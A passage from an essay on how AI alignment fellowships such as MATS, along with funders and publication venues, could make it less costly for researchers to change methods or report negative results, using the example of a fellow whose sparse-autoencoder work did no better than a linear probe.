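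For a bigger change of method, a fellow could find a second adviser. Senior researchers are hard to get, but this person needn't be senior. Someone who finished a project with preference models last year could spot the mistake in Ruth's graph in a ten-minute call. They could also tell an employer how Ruth works without her mentor, although a junior referee's opinion will carry less weight. The mentor and the second adviser may disagree, so the mentor should say at the start who decides what.

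Sometimes a fellow should keep her mentor's method and use his expertise to find out where it fails. If an expert helps her build an SAE and it still performs worse than a probe, that is much better evidence against the method than if a beginner had built the SAE alone. The mentor has to be willing to accept negative results about his method, so before ranking his stream, an applicant could ask when one of his fellows last published one.

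## What can programs, funders and venues change?

Programs, funders and venues can make a researcher's prospects depend less on whether her method works, mainly by judging her work before anyone knows the result and by paying her while she changes direction. Little of the evidence for these measures comes from alignment, and the best comes from psychology journals. No fellowship seems to have published a comparison of fellows with and without these measures.

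### Safeguards inside a program

In 2023 MATS responded to the worry that fellows might defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. It separated support from evaluation so that fellows could raise problems with support staff that they wouldn't raise with their mentors. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a research plan that named the threat being addressed, explained how the project would help and set out the steps. Fellows usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows had also changed mentors during the program when their interests diverged.

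MATS still has the research plan in 2026, and fellows traditionally submit it midway through the program. They also still share meals and housing, and hear about each other's work at weekly lightning talks. MATS doesn't say whether it still separates fellows from the same stream when it assigns rooms.

It is less clear whether support is still separate from evaluation. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, research managers meet weekly with most fellows and mentors, and track fellows' progress as part of their work with mentors. A manager who talks to both can settle misunderstandings quickly, but Ruth might not want to tell him that SAEs are failing if he is going to see her mentor the next day. MATS doesn't mention the old separation in its current FAQ, or any procedure for changing mentors. It may still keep the roles separate and let fellows change mentors, but a fellow who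 doesn't know she can ask for a new mentor probably won't. She can send feedback that only the two co-executive directors will read, but that is a drastic step if she just wants to try linear probes.

MATS could fix this easily by naming a staff member who has no say in evaluations or extensions, and setting a date by which fellows can ask to move. Finding a new mentor would be harder, because most good mentors are already full by then. A second adviser within the stream is easier to arrange. MATS tells applicants to one stream on pandemic modelling that a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group will also give them feedback about once a week.

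Programs could also keep a record of what past fellows tried, including what failed. In a review of its 2024 extension, MATS describes new fellows who were extending an earlier fellow's research but hadn't been introduced to that fellow. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks. MATS thought it would be difficult to make such introductions across whole cohorts, but AI agents could now do much of the searching through old plans and code. If an earlier fellow had found that SAEs were no better than a probe at detecting flattery, Ruth could have learned this in her first week, even if the fellow had never published it.

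### The extension as paid time to change method

The MATS extension is already the largest source of money for researchers changing methods. It pays fellows $7,680 a month for living costs, or about $46,000 over six months, plus an allowance for computing (MATS, 2026). Roughly 80 percent of applicants to the extension are accepted.

MATS has no stated rule that fellows must keep their method, but several features of the extension favour doing so. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the extension as an offer to "continue this collaboration". The mentor's endorsement also counts, and an older version of the MATS FAQ said that its executive, and probably funders, would usually defer to the mentor's judgement. Double-blind review keeps reviewers from favouring a famous mentor's protégé over an unknown fellow, but they can still see whether a fellow's method worked.

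Fellows also want continuity. Almost all fellows in the 2024 extension had applied because their research was just gaining momentum and they wanted to finish it. About 75 percent went on to publish results in some form. One fellow valued the extension because it gave her more time to explore and to collaborate with people in other streams, so it was possible to change direction. But if most fellows simply want to finish their papers, a new rule about endorsements will change the behavior of only a few.

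For those few, MATS could let a fellow apply with a plan for a different method and an endorsement from any senior researcher who knows her work. It could also ask reviewers to score how well the plan responds to what she found in the main phase. A fellow who found that a probe performed as well as her SAE would then have an advantage over one who proposed to improve the SAE without testing a probe.

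Continuing with the same project also carries risk. Five months after the 2024 MATS extension, three of the 18 fellows who answered a follow-up survey were unemployed. MATS attributed this partly to limited backup plans and called these cases a partial failure of its support for departing fellows. The true rate is very uncertain with such a small sample, and nobody has shown that a second method would have helped, but a second method is a fairly good backup plan.

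### Mentor evaluations that don't depend on the result

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a structured evaluation of research taste (the ability to pick promising directions), speed of execution, communication and independence. The employers learned little from ordinary academic letters, which tend to describe every student as brilliant.

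None of these qualities requires the method to have worked, but a mentor may not judge them separately from the result. A fellow whose experiment succeeds seems to have good taste, even if the mentor chose the experiment. To counter this, programs could have mentors rate each fellow at the midpoint, before the decisive comparison, and again at the end. The program would keep both ratings, and a mentor who changed a score would have to explain what the fellow had done to justify the change.

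The program could then estimate how much the result affected the ratings. Suppose fellows whose methods worked averaged 7.5 out of 10 for taste at the midpoint and 7.8 at the end, while those whose methods failed averaged 7.4 and then 7.1. The gap would have grown from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of the extra 0.6 might reflect a real difference in taste, because mentors learn more about a fellow in the second half. But if mentors couldn't give reasons for the wider gap, an employer should probably ignore most of the increase.

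Standard forms can also correct for generous mentors. An 8 is a better score from a mentor who usually gives 6 than from one who usually gives 9. But a mentor with three fellows in a cohort takes years to build up a reliable average. Mentors might also inflate all their scores once they know employers will see them, as they do with letters now. MATS could help by telling employers how each mentor has scored past fellows.

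MATS is well placed to try this. It already collects mentors' evaluations of fellows, and it asks applicants' referees to answer its own questions on a form instead of writing letters. If the extra rating took half an hour per fellow, a cohort of 120 would need 60 hours of mentors' time.

Some employers also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship would. An employer who gives Ruth a new problem for a month sees directly how she works and has less reason to care how SAEs turned out. However, the trial would produce little research, and someone would have to pay her.

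### Short grants for a change of method

A fellow whose extension has ended may need money to learn a new method before she has any results from it. No funder seems to advertise a grant specifically for alignment researchers in this position. The MATS extension is probably the closest, but it is open only to people already in the program.

General grants to individuals can serve the same purpose, but one established source is closing. In 2024, MATS fellows had to find their own money for the extension and generally got it from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of work on risks from AI. EA Funds has since announced that it is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund, which will have a full-time team and focus mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance. It is unclear from the announcement whether the new fund will pay someone to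 spend three months learning a method she has never used.

At the rate MATS pays, such a grant would cost about $23,000 plus computing. Myers found that redirecting established medical scientists even slightly took far more money, but a fellow has no laboratory to convert. The main difficulty is choosing whom to fund. Anyone between jobs can describe the gap as a change of method, and a small grant can take nearly as long to assess as a large one.

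A one-month grant could pay a fellow to write up a negative result before she moves on. Most null results in the social sciences are never written up, and a first paper takes about a month to write. One month's stipend is $7,680, so if a program offered the grant to all 120 fellows in a large cohort and a third of them took it, this would cost about $307,000. The funder could require a public write-up but should not require a conference paper, since the fellow can't control reviewers' decisions.

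Such a grant would offset the income Ruth gives up by writing, though it wouldn't remove the damage to her earlier papers. It would matter most to someone who has no salary, and a fellow with savings or a job offer might not need it.

### Review before the results

In a registered report, reviewers judge a study before the researcher runs it. Suppose Ruth wants to compare SAEs with linear probes. She submits an introduction and a methods section that set out her question, prediction, data and analysis. Reviewers may ask for changes, such as a stronger baseline. Once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as she follows the plan or says where and why she departed from it. She then runs the experiment and writes up the results, and reviewers check the finished paper against the plan.

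In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both.

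Selective publication alone probably can't explain so large a gap. Suppose 44 of every 100 ordinary studies really had positive results and journals published all 44. For 96 percent of the published results to be positive, journals could publish only about two of the 56 negative ones. But in the TESS data on survey experiments, a fifth of the null results were published. Researchers writing ordinary papers must therefore also turn some disappointing results into positive ones, or test safer hypotheses. The second possibility weakens the evidence for registered reports. Papers weren't assigned to the two formats at random, and researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt an idea or want to repeat someone else's study.

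A registered report would also make Ruth decide before she knows the result. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, she already knew that the probe had done as well as her SAE. Reporting this was worth 2 to her, and another use of her time was worth 5. If a journal had already promised to accept the paper, the discount for a negative result would disappear, and reporting would be worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, the same as the alternative. But if she commits before the test and thinks the SAE has an even chance of winning, the expected value is the average of 10 and 5, or 7.5. A researcher who would hide a negative result may therefore still be willing to sign up for a fair test.

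*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis (2021)* points out that registered reports also let reviewers give feedback before a team spends money on computing. A reviewer who asked Ruth for a properly tuned probe at this stage would save her far more trouble than one who asked after she had finished.

Few machine learning venues offer the format. According to *Preregistering NLP Research (2021)*, no known journal for research on language processing did. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research (2023)* found one journal that did, *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*. NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that accepted papers before the experiments were run. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling (2023)* explains that this is hard to organise because somebody has to find qualified reviewers for every proposal. Preregistration is simpler,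 since a researcher only deposits her plan with a third party that records the date. Ruth could do that in an afternoon, but no venue would have promised to publish her result.

Waiting for reviewers is also a bad fit for a 10-week program, especially now that AI agents can run many of the experiments in days. A fellow could spend most of the program waiting for approval to start work that takes a week.

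Programs could adapt the idea without a journal. MATS could have two outside researchers review each fellow's research plan within a few days, and base most of the extension decision on the quality of the plan and how well the fellow carried it out. Fellows would know before the decisive experiment that they wouldn't lose the extension because of a negative result. Reviewers would have to accept sensible changes to the plan, especially when a project starts with a vague question.

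### Venues for refutations and negative results

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued in 2025 that large machine learning conferences should create a separate track for refutations and critiques. They concede that the main tracks sometimes accept such papers and even give them awards, but think reviewers are often indifferent to critiques of work they don't care about and occasionally hostile because of their ties to the criticized work.

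One of their examples resembles Ruth's problem. A team claimed that its new optimiser, an algorithm for training models, beat the standard one. Another researcher found that the team had tuned the standard optimiser badly. He reported this only on social media, because he believed the research community wouldn't value a paper about it. In another case, a critique in the online journal *Distill* received 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticised.

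Reviewers on the proposed track would ask whether a critique was rigorous, addressed a central claim, helped improve later research and changed what people believed about an influential paper. The conference would link the critique to the original paper and invite the original authors to respond. Researchers could also criticize their own work. That option seems to suit Ruth, but her critique would probably fail the test of influence because few people have heard of her flattery paper. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues would have had a much better chance, since it tested a method that hundreds of people were using.

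A refutation can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a defence against adversarial attacks whose critics later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A track that rewarded critiques might also encourage petty ones. A junior researcher could gain a publication from it but antagonize someone who later reviews her work. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal relies partly on anecdotes and personal experience. NeurIPS published it in 2025, in a track for position papers.

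The "Negative Results" type that NeurIPS adopted for main-track papers in 2026 is related but narrower. NeurIPS (2026) warns that the bar for significance and originality is high, and gives two famous papers as examples. One proved that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other showed that the usual theories couldn't explain why neural networks perform well on new data. An ordinary finding that one detector is no better than another would have trouble meeting that bar. Authors can't change a paper's type after submission, so someone who overestimates her result can't move it to the general category.

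NeurIPS also turned the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, into an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) calls negative results and partial failures to reproduce as valuable as confirmations. Papers must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that invites reproducibility studies even though they rarely propose anything new. Schaeffer and colleagues report that even at TMLR, one author had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers.

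The challenge accepted 16 papers in its first year as an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) required submissions to concern work published at a leading conference or journal since 2025. Accepted papers appear in the journal, not in the NeurIPS proceedings, but authors present them at the conference. Ruth could use this route if her flattery paper had appeared at such a venue. Otherwise, she could test a better-known SAE paper and report her own result alongside it.

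Workshops are easier to get into. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) welcomes, among other things, evidence that a metric makes comparisons unfair and early results from approaches outside the mainstream. Other areas of computing have started similar events. A workshop paper impresses employers less than a conference paper, but it gives a fellow something to cite, and other researchers can find it more easily than a slide from her final talk.

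### Do review times suit a fellowship?

Even the faster venues rarely decide before a short fellowship ends. ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements (NetNeg)* (2026) is from another field, but it shows how fast a workshop can be. It accepts two-page abstracts about experiments that went wrong. RecSys' *Second Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) gives the dates for a recommender systems conference.

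| Venue | Submission | Decision | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetNeg workshop | 20 May | 12 June | 23 days |
| RecSys reproducibility track | 5 May | 9 July | 65 days |
| NeurIPS reproducibility track, through TMLR | 4 June suggested | 30 September at the latest | Up to 118 days |

If a fellow finishes a paper seven weeks into a 10-week program, she has 21 days left, which isn't enough even for the workshop. A six-month extension leaves enough time for any of the three if she finishes at the right time of year. TMLR reviews papers all year, so it suits a fellow whose project ends at another time.

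Venues could help fellows more by committing to quick decisions on short papers than by creating another category. Programs could also publish fellows' negative results themselves and name a reviewer who had checked the code. An employer would give these results less weight than a NeurIPS paper, but could read them while the fellow was still applying for jobs.

### The case for making some people stay

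If changing method became very easy, researchers might abandon a good method after a run of bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the general argument in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the one that looks better on the evidence so far, which includes the results of connected colleagues. If all scientists see each other's results, the community agrees quickly, but it can settle on the worse method, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

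A simplified example shows how sharing results can lead every group to abandon a better method. Suppose an established method is known to succeed in half of all tests, and a new one succeeds in 60 percent, though nobody knows this yet. Four groups each test the new method ten times, and will drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of the tests they see. If they pool their 40 results, they have about a 7 percent chance of seeing fewer than 20 successes, in which case all four return to the old method.

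A group that sees only its own ten results is more likely to be misled, and has a 17 percent chance of giving up. But all four groups give up less than once in a thousand times, so usually at least one carries on and can later show the others what they missed.

This protection is a drawback when the new method is worse. If the method's true success rate is only 40 percent, there is a 13 percent chance that researchers who pool their results would keep using it. With separate groups, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one would keep using it. Zollman found that stubborn initial beliefs can protect a good method much as limited communication does, but that the two together can prevent a community from ever agreeing. He concluded that a field needs only temporary diversity.

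A single-method record could keep a researcher working on a method despite discouraging results, much as a stubborn belief would. Ruth may stay with SAEs because she has a lot to lose by leaving, and if SAEs turn out to be useful, the field will be glad that somebody stayed. AI agents make it easier to run more tests, so discouraging results are less likely to be pure bad luck. But more tests don't help if the first version of a method is badly designed, because even a thousand tests of that version will all be discouraging. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells the people who oversee reviews that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first, and that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment.

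However, career pressure is a poor way to keep people working on a method. In Zollman's model, the scientists who persist are useful because they keep producing honest results that others can learn from. A researcher who persists because her record depends on the method has a reason to hide its failures. Someone with a permanent post and a good idea for fixing the method's main flaw may be better suited to continue the work.

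Programs and funders can instead openly pay researchers to keep working on an out-of-favour method. A funder could offer two people a year's salary to do this, require them to publish every comparison with a baseline, and set a date to reconsider. At the MATS stipend this would cost about $184,000 plus computing. Suppose the four groups in the example had dropped the new method after 19 successes in 40 tests. If the two researchers ran another 40, they could expect 24 successes, which would bring the total to 43 out of 80, or 54 percent. The other groups would then have a reason to return. If the method kept failing, the two would lose a year's progress but not their reputations, since everyone would know they had been hired to test it.

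### Which measures to try first

The ranking below weighs the evidence for each measure against its cost. The order is a matter of judgement, because nobody has tested any of these measures on alignment fellows.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide extensions mostly on plans and execution | Indirect, from registered reports in psychology | A few hours of review per fellow |
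| 2 | Rate fellows before and after the result | Employers asked for standard evaluations | About half an hour per fellow |
| 3 | Separate support staff and a clear way to change mentor | MATS reported doing both in 2023, without measuring the effect | Staff time and spare places with mentors |
| 4 | One-month grants to write up a negative result | Authors seldom write up null results | $7,680 each |
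| 5 | Three-month grants to learn another method | Indirect, from studies of established scientists | About $23,000 each |
| 6 | Registered reports at journals | The strongest, though not from an experiment | Months of waiting |
| 7 | More tracks for refutations and negative results | Mostly anecdotes | Reviewers' time |
| 8 | Paid places for out-of-favour methods | A theoretical model | About $92,000 per person per year |

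Registered reports rank below measures with weaker evidence because a fellow on a 10-week program can hardly use them. They would rank near the top for a researcher with a two-year job. Paid places for unpopular methods rank last because they mainly protect the method and help only the few researchers who get them. A funder who cared more about the field's choice of methods than about careers could reasonably rank them higher.

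The top two measures would also work better together. If Ruth's extension no longer depended on the result but her mentor's evaluation still did, she would gain six months of funding but might still struggle to find a job afterwards.
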